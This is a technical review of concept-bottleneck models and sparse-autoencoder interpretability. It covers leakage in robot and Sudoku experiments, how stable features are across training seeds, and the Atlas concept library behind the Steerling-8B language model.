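Correction lowered accuracy on the machine-made concept sets. For example, the basic model's accuracy on machine-labelled concepts fell from 71.9 to 53.6 per cent after full correction. The choice of concepts can't explain the fall, because correction helped on the discovered set, which contains the same twelve concepts.

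To find the cause, Skirzyński and colleagues repeated the corrections but supplied the model's own answers, rounded to yes or no. Suppose the model gives "round head" a value of 0.70 for a typical Glorp and 0.60 for a typical Drent, although both have round heads. The second step can use this difference to tell them apart. Rounding turns both values into "yes", which removes the difference without changing the model's answer. Supplying the true answer, also "yes", has the same effect.

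If accuracy falls about as much with the model's own answers as with the true ones, the fall comes from losing the graded values. The table shows the basic model's results for only the robots selected for correction, averaged over corrections of up to one, up to three and all concepts.

| Concept set | Change with own rounded answers | Change with true answers |
|---|---|---|
| True | 0.0 | +25.4 |
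| Discovered | 0.0 | +27.7 |
| Machine-labelled | −11.3 | −14.7 |
| Written by a language model | −7.8 | −7.8 |
| CLIP words | −5.2 | −5.2 |

The changes are in percentage points. With the first two sets, the basic model already passes yes/no answers to its second step, so rounding has no effect. With the machine-made sets, it passes graded scores, and most or all of the loss appears even when no answer changes. The model had been using information in the scores beyond whether the concept was present, which is called leakage.

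For the machine-made sets, the diagnostic turns a "yes" into a score near the top of the training range and a "no" into one near the bottom. This is imperfect, because it also removes legitimate doubt, and a model might do worse simply because such extreme scores were rare in training. But robot parts are either present or absent, so the graded scores can't be measuring how much of a part is present, as they might with bone spurs.

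Concepts can also be useful even if the score falls when the model receives its own answers. With the true set, the CEM lost 16.4 points when it received its own rounded answers and gained 18.0 when it received the true ones. Rounding removed information that the model had been using, but the true answers more than made up for the loss. A similar fall in both columns is a warning sign, because the true answers then help no more than the model's own.

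Skirzyński and colleagues found a related pattern in two real datasets, Derm7pt for melanoma and the first 25 species of CUB. They compared concept labels from people with labels based on CLIP's similarity scores. The middle column of the table shows results with up to two corrections on Derm7pt and up to ten on CUB.

| Dataset and concept labels | No correction | A few corrections | Full correction |
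|---|---|---|---|
| Derm7pt, clinicians | 69.0% | 73.6% | 83.8% |
| Derm7pt, CLIP | 69.7% | 60.0% | 68.8% |
| CUB, crowd workers | 39.6% | 42.5% | 70.6% |
| CUB, CLIP | 84.8% | 83.3% | 44.5% |

Before correction, the CLIP-based models look at least as good as the others, and far better on birds (CUB). A few corrections hurt both CLIP-based models, and full correction nearly halves the accuracy on birds. The CUB figures come from a single training run on about 1,400 images, so the exact numbers may be unreliable, but a 40-point fall is unlikely to be noise.

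### A complete set with a weak second step

The Sudoku task isolates another cause of failure. A board is valid if each of its nine rows, nine columns and nine blocks contains every digit from 1 to 9 once. The 27 concepts record whether each of these conditions holds, so together they determine the label. Skirzyński and colleagues required the models to reach 99 per cent accuracy on the boards they judged and to defer the rest to a person.

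The concepts helped greatly here. With clear images, every concept model could classify at least half of the boards, while the unrestricted model could classify almost none. The concept models learn to check each condition separately, whereas the unrestricted model must learn the whole rule at once.

Small detector errors still mattered because the list of conditions is long. In clear images, the basic model got 97.5 per cent of the conditions right but made at least one error on a quarter of the boards. In blurry images, it got 92.3 per cent right and made at least one error on 59 per cent of the boards.

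Correcting every concept value can still leave errors, even when the set is sufficient, because the model's second step may combine the concepts badly. When Skirzyński and colleagues supplied all 27 true values for the boards that the basic model had deferred in clear images, it still deferred 42 per cent of them. Its second step gave boards with two broken conditions an 89 per cent chance of being valid, although a single broken condition makes a board invalid.

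Writing the known rule into the second step avoids this problem and protects the model from bad labels. When 30 per cent of the training labels were wrong, the model with the known rule lost no accuracy, the model with a learned second step lost about 5 points, and the unrestricted model lost about 20. But a developer can do this only if someone knows the rule, which is plausible for checking forms and much less so for predicting pain from an X-ray.

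### A test for real tasks

A practitioner can copy the main robot experiment if people have labelled the concepts. The practitioner gives the second step the true value of every concept in every test case, then compares its accuracy with that of the best available unrestricted model. Using the true values removes detector errors from the comparison. Correcting every case is better than correcting only the uncertain ones, as Skirzyński and colleagues did, because a model can be confidently wrong.

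If the corrected concept model still performs worse, the set is probably missing something, provided that the concept labels are accurate and a more flexible second step doesn't close the gap. The discovered robot concepts fail in this way. The workers' labels for birds seem to fail too, since predicting species from them gives 70.6 per cent accuracy, while the CLIP-based model reaches 84.8 per cent on the same species, but noisy labels could explain that gap as easily as missing attributes.

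If the corrected model does better than the unrestricted model, the set has passed a useful test but may still be insufficient. The "true" robot concepts beat the unrestricted model by four points even though they didn't include elbows. The corrected model has an advantage because the true values can include facts that are nearly invisible in the picture, such as whether a robot has knees. That advantage can hide how much worse the model does because a concept is missing.

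The result also depends on the label, so a set can pass the test for one label and fail it for another. Under the simple rule, the discovered set reached 94.1 per cent accuracy after full correction, compared with 87.5 per cent from always answering "Glorp". The set lacked the same foot shapes, but if the published weights are right, feet decide the type only for robots with knees and an open mouth.

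The ten knee findings easily pass the test when the label is the grade, because the radiologists' values for them predict the grade far better than Koh and colleagues' unrestricted model does. The test would be harder if the label were reported pain.

The robot experiments can't show how many real tasks have a valid concept set, because Skirzyński and colleagues wrote a rule that uses nameable body parts, which guaranteed that a nearly complete list of concepts existed. They expect a result to carry over to real tasks that share its mechanism, such as a concept list based on too small a sample, but they tested only some of the mechanisms that could matter. They also warn that models may be less accurate on real data than on these simplified tasks.

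Realistic pictures with one known feature altered are a compromise between invented robots and real photographs. *SUB* (2025) provides 38,400 artificial bird images based on 33 CUB species. In each image, one attribute, such as wing colour, is replaced with one that the species doesn't normally have. A detector that infers wing colour from the species will get these images wrong. The concept models in the study struggled to identify the right attributes, as one would expect from models trained on species-wide labels.

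## Whether independent searches arrive at the same concepts

Unlike the robot experiments, real tasks don't start with a rule that somebody wrote, but we can still look for their concepts indirectly. If a domain has a single stable set of concepts, separate searches should find the same set, even when they use different datasets, training runs, search methods or experts.

Agreement between searches, like agreement between readers, would not prove that a list is right. Disagreement can also be harmless, as when two lists use different words for one finding ("bone spur" and "osteophyte") or describe it in different detail ("spur" and "spur on the inner edge"). Two lists count against the idea of a single vocabulary when they contain different information and still work equally well.

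The three melanoma checklists are a mild example among experts, since their criteria differ but doctors using them performed about equally well.

### Several good lists for the same data

*Diverse Concept Proposals for Concept Bottleneck Models* (Brown, Havasi and Doshi-Velez, 2022) describes a method that searches data for several concept sets at once. It uses random sampling to generate many small concept models fitted to the same data, discards the inaccurate ones, and picks 20 that differ from one another. An expert can then choose the one that makes the most sense.

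The first test used an artificial dataset with six clusters of points arranged in a hexagon. Each concept is a straight line, and its value records which side of the line a point is on. There are 15 possible lines, a model needs at least three of them, and seven combinations classify the points accurately. The best versions of the method found six of these combinations. Other versions, which differed only in how they picked the final 20 proposals, found just one. A developer using one of those versions might have concluded that the task had only one concept set.

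The second dataset contained 2,252 sets of readings from MIMIC-III, a collection of hospital records. Each set gave a patient's blood pressure, temperature, breathing rate, heart rate and blood oxygen. Brown and colleagues defined one concept per reading: whether the reading had crossed a clinically undesirable threshold. A patient needed urgent attention if at least two readings had crossed their thresholds. The method found four of the five concepts without being given their definitions, but missed the one for blood pressure.

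Brown and colleagues also report that the correct explanation appeared within the first three proposals for a whole concept set. That is hard to reconcile with the missing blood pressure concept, unless those proposals contained fewer than five concepts. When they gave the method breathing rate as one of the concepts, it found only one or two of the other four.

Finding four of the five concepts is weak evidence of convergence because the task was unusually easy. The researchers computed the label from the same concepts that the method was looking for, and each concept depended on a single input number, whereas no single pixel in an X-ray shows whether a bone spur is present. The result shows that a search can recover concepts that define a label, but not that a real outcome, such as death, has a unique set of concepts.

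The hexagon is more informative because it shows what happens when several sets are equally good. They are equally accurate, so the choice between them has to depend on which concepts people can understand and check. Having several sets improves the chance that at least one is usable, but it weakens any claim that the chosen concepts are *the* reasons for a prediction. One model might flag a patient for fast breathing and low oxygen, while another flags the same patient for fever and a fast heartbeat. Even if both models are equally accurate, a nurse would check different things depending on which one the hospital had bought.

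### Searching inside a trained model

Another approach is to look for concepts inside a model that already performs well. Sparse autoencoders, which supplied AnyBottle's candidate features, do this. GPT-2 small, an old language model, represents each piece of text as a list of 768 numbers, x. The autoencoder turns x into a longer list, f, in which most values are zero, and then tries to rebuild x from it:

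f = σ(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂f + b₂

Training sets the values of W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂, and σ turns negative values into zeros. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f)

where the first part is the error in rebuilding x, and S(f) is a penalty for using many features at once. A common variant called TopK has no penalty and keeps only the k largest values. Each position in f is a feature, and the matching column of W₂ is its direction, the pattern it adds to the rebuilt list. To name a feature, people or language models look at the texts that activate it.

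Training starts from random numbers set by a seed. If the features are the model's own concepts, training with a different seed should produce the same features. Researchers test this by comparing the directions of features from runs with different seeds. The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. The usual threshold for a match is 0.7, which allows an angle of about 46 degrees. Two random directions in a 768-dimensional space are almost always close to perpendicular, so a match is very unlikely to be due to chance, but matched features can still differ in meaning.

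Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of TopK autoencoders on the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed. They paired each feature with one partner in the other run and counted it as shared if both its encoder and decoder directions matched. The two runs shared 42 per cent of about 32,000 features on the small model Pythia-160M, and 30 per cent of 131,000 features on the larger Llama 3 8B. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35 per cent of a run's features appeared in none of the other eight.

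*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) reports much better agreement, with 94 per cent of features matched between GPT-2 autoencoders of the same size. Paulo and Belrose attribute such high figures to smaller dictionaries (a dictionary is the full list of features) and to a different type of autoencoder. In their own tests, features also matched more often between autoencoders with a sparsity penalty than between TopK ones, and less often when dictionaries were larger.

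Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured more precisely how often separate training runs find the same features by training 96 TopK autoencoders on GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. They called a feature stable if it had a match in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, and unstable if it had one in at most 5 per cent. They also tested other designs, including JumpReLU, which learns a separate activation threshold for each feature.

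| Design | Active features | Variation explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparsity penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |

"Variation explained" is the share of the variation in the model's internal numbers that the autoencoder reproduces. The design with a penalty is the most stable but reproduces the least. JumpReLU reproduces as much as TopK with fewer unstable features, so some of the instability comes from the search method rather than the language model. With longer training, the share of unstable features in the main TopK setting fell, then levelled off at about 8 per cent.

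### A clear description can belong to a feature that never returns

Paulo and Belrose found that shared features are easier to describe on average, but many features that fail to reappear also have good descriptions, so they can't all be dismissed as meaningless. For example, one unshared feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.865 out of 1 when a language model used it to predict where the feature would be active. The feature's assigned partner in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to short strings of characters inside longer words.

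Gerasimov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on an untrained version of GPT-2 with random weights. Some of the features still received high scores for their descriptions, but very few were stable. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) cites a similar finding by Korznikov and colleagues that random features did as well as trained ones on automated descriptions and two other common tests. Checking stability therefore reveals a failure that a convincing description can hide, much as the Roman-law control did for concept lists.

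It can't replace the other tests, though. A detector that always mistakes a hospital's stamp for a bone spur would be perfectly stable.

### One "Einstein" or six smaller concepts

The number of features in an autoencoder also affects which concepts it finds. Leask and colleagues trained autoencoders with between 768 and 98,304 features on GPT-2, then moved features from larger autoencoders into smaller ones. Some of these features helped the smaller autoencoder reconstruct GPT-2's activations more accurately, so they contained information it had missed. Others duplicated information it already had.

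Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no match in the smallest. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure", and no feature in the smallest dictionary was similar to it. A developer with only the smallest dictionary would not have known that this concept was missing.

Larger dictionaries also combine concepts. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can have six features, one for each colour and one for each shape, and use two of them to describe a blue square. A larger one can have a feature for each of the nine combinations and use only one. The penalty on active features favours the combined features, even though they add no information.

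To test whether real features combine in this way, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the directions of 49,152 features from the first. It broke a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model picked the right feature from five options 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. But the parts accounted for only 55 per cent of the variation in the directions.

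Medical lists involve the same choice, since they can treat "spiculated nodule" as one concept or split it into "nodule" and "spikes at the edge". Leask and colleagues conclude that no dictionary size gives the one correct list, and advise choosing a size that suits the task.

### Different features, same information

Two searches can return different features that contain the same information, just as one can describe a knee's joint space by its inner and outer widths or by their average and difference.

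Gerasimov and colleagues argue that many unstable features differ in this way. These features rarely reappear individually, but together they cover much the same part of the model's internal space in every run. To check that this could happen, they built artificial data from 100 known features, with 80 pointing in generic directions and 20 lying in one plane. The autoencoders found the 80 generic features in almost every run, while features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

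The unstable features also seem to matter less. Removing them barely affected how well the autoencoder reconstructed GPT-2's activations, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones to compensate for how rarely they are active. Descriptions of unstable features more often mention fragments of words, while those of stable features more often mention phrases. If this held for medical models, two searches could differ in thousands of features and still both find the ones that matter most. But importance was averaged over ordinary text, so a rarely active feature could still be decisive for a rare disease.

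The shared part of the space is also large. By Gerasimov and colleagues' measure, the unstable features span about 60 to 65 per cent of the available dimensions, compared with about 80 per cent for the stable ones. Agreement between searches on such a large region is much weaker than agreement on concepts. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that every unstable feature arises in this way.

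A concept model needs concepts that people can understand, so it isn't enough for two sets to share the same information. A radiologist can correct "bone spur" but not a plane in a 768-dimensional space. Both descriptions of the joint space are useful because people understand all four measurements. If people can name the directions in only one of two equivalent sets, only that set is a candidate concept set.

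*PhysSAE* (2026) makes a similar distinction for networks that solve physics equations. Features from autoencoders trained with different random seeds had an average similarity of only about 0.35, and the paper describes them as "different but equally valid decompositions". *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) tests whether matched features have the same effect on a model's output. It does not establish whether matched features would get the same name in each run, which a developer of a concept set would most need to know.

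### Making searches more consistent

Better methods can reduce the disagreement. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) replaced the encoder, which estimates all feature values in one quick step, with a separate calculation of the best values for each input. Across four small vision and language models, the average similarity between matched features from different runs was 0.84. That is 17.6 per cent above the average of six existing methods, but only 1.9 per cent above the best of them. On a second measure, which compares how active the matched features are on the same inputs, the improvement over the best existing method was 13.3 per cent.

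Choi and colleagues also tested whether consistent features are more likely to be correct. In artificial data with known features, similarity between runs correlated with recovery of the true features (r = 0.90). They note that consistency alone doesn't show that the features are correct. One version of their method was slightly more consistent than the final one but produced thousands of near-duplicate features, so high similarity can also come from finding the same few features repeatedly.

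The level of detail still depended on the size of the dictionary. A feature for golden retrievers in a small dictionary corresponded to six in a larger one, including features for fur, tails, muzzle shapes and puppies. All of these could be good concepts for recognising dogs, but consistency between runs of the same size doesn't determine how many of them a list should include.

All these experiments search for everything a general model represents, whereas a medical task may need only ten concepts. Two searches for the signs of arthritis might still agree even if dictionaries of 131,000 features overlap little. A more relevant test would be to run a task-specific search, such as AnyBottle's, on several independently trained dictionaries, have people name the selected features without seeing the other lists, and compare the names.

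### Contradictory signs as a clue to a missing concept

Features found inside a model can also help to check a list of concepts that people have written. Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept frustration*, look for a specific kind of conflict between the features and the list. For example, a traveller who believes the Earth is flat might describe positions by their distance from the North Pole and from the South Pole. She expects one distance to grow as the other shrinks. But digging towards the centre of the Earth shortens both, and she can't explain this with her two concepts because she lacks a third, depth.

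In general, let r and l be two known concepts, and let j be a feature that an autoencoder found. Z is the similarity between the two known concepts, and S is the similarity between a known concept and the feature. The three are "frustrated" if

sign(Z_rl) ≠ sign(S_rj × S_lj)

Suppose the similarity between the two distances is −0.6, and their similarities to depth are −0.5 and −0.4. The product of the last two is +0.20, which has the opposite sign to −0.6, so the condition holds. The size of the product, 0.20, measures the strength of the conflict. If several features conflict with a pair, the pair's score is the largest of these values.

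Ordinary cosine similarity treats all directions in the model's internal space alike, even those irrelevant to the task. Parisini and colleagues therefore give more weight to directions that strongly affect an unrestricted model's prediction, especially when that model is unsure. They compared the two measures in 50 simulations of a round Earth and 50 of a flat Earth, in which models had to predict whether a buried treasure was within a certain distance. The task-based score was higher on the round Earth (p = 0.0054), but there was no clear difference in the score based on ordinary similarity (p = 0.118). A p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if there were no real effect.

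The first p-value is somewhat too low because Parisini and colleagues chose which uncertain cases to include after seeing which range best separated the two worlds. They report similar but weaker results for the other ranges.

They then tried two real tasks, recognising sarcasm in 28,000 news headlines and telling gulls from terns in 887 photographs from CUB. For each task, they trained one concept model with two concepts and another that also included a third.

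| Task | Two known concepts | Their relation | Third concept | Its relation to each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | Positive sentiment, negative sentiment | Negative | Intensity of sentiment | Positive, positive |
| Gull or tern | White upperparts, gull-like shape | Positive | Solid wing pattern | Positive, negative |

In both tasks, the task-based conflict between the first two concepts was larger when the model lacked the third (p = 0.0488 each time), while the ordinary measure showed no difference. These results are encouraging but thin, because the p-values are only just below the usual cutoff of 0.05 and come from ten training rounds that reuse most of the same data. Parisini and colleagues also picked the third concept in advance, knowing that it formed the right pattern. They showed that the score responds to a concept they had hidden, which is easier than finding one that nobody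 has thought of.

The test can also miss concepts. On the flat Earth, depth still affects the distance to the treasure, so the two known concepts are insufficient there too. But depth is unrelated to them, so it causes no contradiction. In medicine, the test could likewise miss a decisive finding that occurs independently of the listed ones.

A contradiction doesn't prove that a concept is missing, since three quantities can all be negatively related to one another without inconsistency. The result also depends on the autoencoder's features, which can change with the random seed. A developer could repeat the test with several autoencoders and treat a recurring conflict as a reason to look at the inputs that activate the feature, but someone would still have to work out what the feature means.

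### Learning concepts from a machine

People may be able to learn a useful feature that has no name. In the AlphaZero study mentioned earlier, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues showed four top grandmasters positions that illustrated concepts from the program, which had learned chess by playing against itself. All four got better at solving such positions. Schut and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero's knowledge may include things about chess that humans don't know but could learn.

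So people may be able to understand a concept that is missing from today's vocabulary. But the study involved only four people, all among the best chess players in the world, and a radiologist with average training might find an unfamiliar pattern much harder to learn. A grandmaster can also find the right move without being able to say whether a given concept is present, and a concept model needs people who can label the concept and agree with one another. Researchers could test this by asking several trained players to label new positions separately and measuring their agreement with kappa.

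In the position paper *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025), Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argue that people should invent words for such concepts. They assume that humans and machines divide up the world differently, so existing words will often fit a machine's concepts badly. A good new word would be general enough to reuse and specific enough to convey something precise. They taught a language model new words that control the length and variety of its answers, which shows that a machine can learn a word for something people already understand. The AlphaZero study is better evidence that people can learn concepts from a machine, which is harder.

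Medicine has always added words this way. "Tree-in-bud" is an invented name for a lung finding, and it was one of the findings on which readers agreed best. So a new name can become a reliable concept if people can learn to recognise what it refers to.

### Fixed or growing lists

A valid concept set can change over time, but it has to stay fixed while a particular model is in use. Otherwise a correction made in March might mean something else in June. Developers can add concepts between versions, but each addition needs labels, and they have to test the whole set again. In Parisini and colleagues' experiments, adding a third concept also changed how the model represented the first two, so a detector that passed its checks in the old version may fail them in the new one.

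Allowing lists to grow makes it more plausible that a valid set exists, but it also makes the claim harder to refute, because a supporter can blame any failure on an unnamed concept. To make the claim testable, a developer could say in advance how much each added concept should improve predictions on new cases when people supply the concept values. If the list becomes too long to read before it predicts as well as the best unrestricted model, the developer has good reason to doubt that the task has a usable set.

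## A concept library for general language: Atlas and Steerling-8B

A short list of concepts can easily miss something, so one response is to build a list large and general enough to leave little out. Guide Labs, a company that develops interpretable AI models, has tried this for written language in general. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Atlas, a library of 33,732 concepts, compared with the four or ten aspects that researchers use for restaurant reviews. It also describes Steerling-8B, a language model with about eight billion adjustable parameters, trained to predict text with the help of Atlas. The Guide Labs team wrote the paper, and the company offers the model to users, so it has an interest in favourable results.

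### Why the company built its own library

Madsen and colleagues argue that no existing list of concepts is adequate for general language. One earlier dictionary takes its 40,000 entries from the most frequent words in a collection of English texts, but a single word can't express an idea such as "ranked-choice ballot counting". Sparse autoencoders find more complex features, but these can be unstable and may not mean anything to people. Lists made for one task, such as "sport" and "business" for sorting news, are clear but far too narrow for a model that also processes mathematics and computer code.

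They set five requirements for a better library:

1. It covers several levels of detail, from "machine learning" down to a single technique.
2. Its concepts apply to short passages, not just whole documents.
3. It covers style, such as tone and formality, as well as topic.
4. It represents the full range of text that the model learns from.
5. People with suitable expertise can understand the concepts and would want to use them to assess a model.

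None of these is the same as sufficiency. The fourth comes closest, but a library can cover every subject in a collection of texts and still omit what determines the next word.

### From documents to concepts

The work began with 6.6 million documents, including web pages, academic papers, mathematics, code, and questions with answers. Software split them into 44 million passages of roughly 150 tokens (words or parts of words), or 256 for mathematics and code. The language model Mistral Small then wrote 10 to 15 free-form tags for each passage. For a scene in which cartoon characters go fishing, the tags included "anime", "storytelling", "casual" and "fishing-techniques". This produced about 500 million tags, of which 14 million were distinct.

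The next step grouped tags with similar meanings, such as "missing pet" and "missing dog". Madsen and colleagues chose 80,000 groups because coherence improved as the number of groups increased, up to about that point. They had Mistral Small rate each group's coherence and discarded about 17,000 that scored too low. Mistral Small then named each remaining group and described it in one sentence. Merging near-duplicates left more than 33,000 groups.

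About 33,606 of the final concepts come from this process. The other 126 come from fixed lists: 80 tones, 38 references to demographic groups and 8 categories relevant to AI alignment.

The mix of subjects in the library reflects the texts. Science accounts for 38 per cent of the concepts and medicine for 8 per cent (about 2,700 concepts). A different number of groups, or a different threshold for merging them, would have divided subjects more or less finely. As with the autoencoder dictionaries of different sizes, the method does not identify one correct level of detail.

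Finally, Madsen and colleagues trained a smaller model, the annotator, on 2.3 million passages to assign concepts to new text. It then labelled about 11 billion passages, far more than people could label by hand.

### How accurate the labels are

A language model checked each step by rating how well a tag or concept fitted its passage, from 1 to 5. Madsen and colleagues count a 2 as a success. This is lenient, because the instructions define 2 as "weakly present/tangentially related", which includes a surface-level mention.

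| What the judge rated | Average score | Scoring at least 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Free-form tags | 3.62 | 97.5% of tags |
| Library concepts, assigned through the tags | 3.50 | 98.0% of concepts |
| Concepts assigned by the annotator to new passages | 2.94 | 95.5% of passage averages |

The last row matters most because Steerling-8B learned from the annotator's labels. Their average score is just below 3 ("moderately present"). The percentage in that row is easier to achieve than the others, because a passage can average 2 or more even if some of its labels are wrong.

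The judge is also Mistral Small, so the same model wrote the tags, named the concepts and scored the results. Human ratings on samples of 50 passages were about 0.4 points higher than the judge's, which suggests that its scores weren't too high. But the judge rated only the concepts assigned to a passage, so the scores wouldn't fall if a passage about a court case lacked the label "contract law".

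### Whether people recognise the concepts

A language model can give a plausible name to a group of tags that have little in common, and another can approve it. Madsen and colleagues therefore tested the names on people, without showing them the original passages. For each concept, they listed the words that are unusually common in its passages, using the ratio

lift(w, c) = P(w | c) / P(w)

where P(w | c) is the frequency of word w in passages with concept c, and P(w) is its frequency overall. If "leash" makes up one word in 1,000 in passages about missing pets and one in 100,000 elsewhere, its lift is about 100.

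In the first phase, nine people saw such lists for 100 concepts from different subject areas. They named each list they saw and rated from 1 to 5 whether its words formed a recognisable concept. The average of the 303 ratings was 3.52, with 55 per cent at 4 or 5 and 17 per cent at 1 or 2. Agreement was moderate, with differences between the lists accounting for about 43 per cent of the variation in ratings. For 53 per cent of concepts, everyone who rated the list agreed on whether it was coherent.

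In the second phase, eight people rated how well different names fitted the lists for 34 of the concepts. They didn't know where each name came from, and nobody rated a name they had written.

| Origin of the name | Average fit (1 to 5) | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Atlas | 3.98 | 205 |
| Another person, in the first phase | 3.50 | 402 |
| A different concept with a similar name | 2.72 | 205 |
| A different concept from a nearby subject | 2.08 | 205 |
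| Deliberately vague filler | 1.62 | 8 |

An Atlas name beats a human one with a probability of 0.62 (margin of error 0.58 to 0.66), which is good evidence that the naming step doesn't just invent plausible phrases. The advantage was larger when people had found the words coherent, as one would expect if the names describe something real.

However, the study doesn't quite test what Madsen and colleagues set out to test. They say that finding a label reasonable isn't enough, because the person might not have arrived at it independently. In the first phase, people came up with their own names, but the published results show how well people thought Atlas's names fitted, not how often their own names meant the same thing. For example, one person might call a list "dog training" and another might call it "pet care", and both might then approve of Atlas's "animal behaviour".

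The study also did not test whether two people would assign the same concept to the same passage, and interventions depend on that agreement. With 33,732 concepts, many will be similar, and a wrong name that resembled the right one still scored 2.72 on average.

Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that the study validates their way of naming concepts rather than each concept in the library. Some lists were noisy, and some concepts needed expertise that participants may have lacked. The second phase covered only 34 concepts, about 0.1 per cent of the library, so a developer who wanted to use its medical concepts would have to check them separately.

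### Named concepts, unnamed features and a remainder

Steerling-8B learned by filling in hidden tokens in blocks of 64, so its label is the missing token. Like other language models, it turns the surrounding text into a long list of numbers, h, and computes a score for every possible token from h. Before it does so, a concept module splits h into three parts:

h = Σ kᵢKᵢ + Σ uⱼUⱼ + ε

Each kᵢ is the model's estimate, from 0 to 1, that named concept i is present, and Kᵢ is the pattern of numbers that this concept adds. The second sum does the same for 101,196 features that nobody labelled in advance. Madsen and colleagues call these "unknown concepts", but they are only features until somebody names them. ε is whatever the two sums don't reproduce.

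A token's score is a weighted sum of the numbers in h, so it splits exactly into the same three parts. Suppose the model has to complete "The referee awarded a …" and "penalty" is one candidate. The named concepts might contribute 2 points to its score, the unnamed features 5 and the remainder 1, for a total of 8. The finished model uses at most 32 named concepts and 128 unnamed features for each token, so a person could read the names of all the named concepts used in a prediction, even though the whole library is too large to read.

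Guide Labs' *Steering Interpretable Language Models* overstates the module's effect when it says the module "forces every prediction through human-interpretable concepts", because the unnamed features and the remainder both bypass the named concepts. The remainder guarantees that the three parts always add up to h. If the model wrongly estimated that a passage was about gardening, the first sum would change, the remainder would change by the opposite amount, and the prediction would stay the same.

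Simulus, a user of the forum LessWrong, worried in *simulus shortform* that training a model to match concept labels could make it look interpretable even if the concepts had no causal effect on its decisions. The named concepts do have an effect in one sense, since changing one while holding the other parts fixed changes the scores by a known amount. But the exact split can't show that the model needed the concepts, because the sum would be the same with any estimates. During training, Madsen and colleagues randomly removed some of the remainder to discourage the model from relying on it. How well this worked has to be measured.

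### How much of a prediction the concepts carry

The share of a prediction that runs through named concepts would be the most direct evidence of whether the library is sufficient. Madsen and colleagues report a measure called concept contribution, but it combines the named concepts with the unnamed features:

concept contribution = (|named| + |unnamed|) / (|named| + |unnamed| + |remainder|)

For "penalty", this measure is (2 + 5) / 8 = 0.875, although the named concepts supply only a quarter of the score. The measure also doesn't show whether contributions cancel out. If the named concepts added 4 points, the unnamed features subtracted 3 and the remainder added 1, the result would still be 0.875, but the remainder would make up half of the final score of 2.

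Steerling-8B's actual values are similar, and the table shows them after each stage of training. "Match with name" is Mistral Small's average rating, from 1 to 5, of how well a concept's name fits the tokens that the concept makes most likely. "Overlap" measures the statistical dependence between the named and unnamed parts, and lower is better.

| Stage | Concept contribution | Match with name | Overlap |
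|---|---|---|---|
| Main training | 0.851 | 3.73 | 1.91 |
| Further training, with more mathematics and code | 0.876 | 3.77 | 1.55 |
| Training to follow instructions | 0.893 | 3.81 | 2.86 |

The remainder therefore accounts for about 11 to 15 per cent of the total. These figures don't show whether the other 85 to 89 per cent comes mostly from named concepts or from unnamed features.

Madsen and colleagues also trained smaller models to see how the measures change with computing power. Concept contribution, the match with names and the separation between named and unnamed parts all improved with more computing power, which they take as evidence that larger models become easier to understand. They fitted two curves to the small models' concept contribution. The curve that uses only computing power rises towards 1 and predicted 0.915 for Steerling-8B, which reached 0.876. The other curve uses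 model size and amount of training text as separate inputs, fits the small models much better and levels off at about 0.86. So the remainder may not shrink much further, and the share of the named concepts alone could fall if the unnamed features grew.

A fourth measure, the model's error in detecting the named concepts, also improved with scale. Its value of 0.002 is less impressive than it looks, because the measure averages over the whole library and almost all concepts are absent from any one passage. In its test, the annotator assigned about eight concepts per passage. At that rate, a model that gave every concept the same small probability, regardless of the text, would score about 0.0023.

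An experiment with a smaller model gives more direct evidence that the named concepts are insufficient. Without the remainder, concept contribution was 1 by definition, but the model got much worse at predicting text. On HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the right ending for a description from four options, it scored about 31 per cent without the remainder and 36 per cent with it. Since guessing scores 25 per cent, the model lost almost half of its margin over chance. It still had all the unnamed features, so the named concepts alone would presumably do worse.

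In another experiment, the smaller model's language performance barely depended on whether its concepts kept their meaning. During training, the annotator's labels sometimes replaced the model's own estimates, which is meant to prevent leakage. When Madsen and colleagues phased out these replacements completely during the main training, the match between concepts and names stalled at about 2.6, compared with 3.7 when they kept half of them. The model predicted text equally well in both cases, the same pattern as with the Roman-law words.

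Some evidence suggests that Steerling-8B's concepts keep part of their meaning. Madsen and colleagues added a concept's pattern to the model's internal numbers while it wrote, and had Mistral Small rate from 0 to 2 how clearly the concept appeared in the text. After the main training, the average over 72 randomly chosen concepts was 1.07, compared with 0.03 without the addition and 0.91 when they described the concept in the prompt instead. But the text was less fluent than with a prompt, and about a third of the concepts never became active at any strength. After they trained the model to respond to such additions, the average rose to 1.25.

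### The cost in performance

Steerling-8B's average scores are within about 10 per cent of those of open models of similar size, whose developers used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. The table gives average scores, in per cent, on seven tests before the models were trained to follow instructions and on six partly different tests afterwards.

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
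| Llama 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
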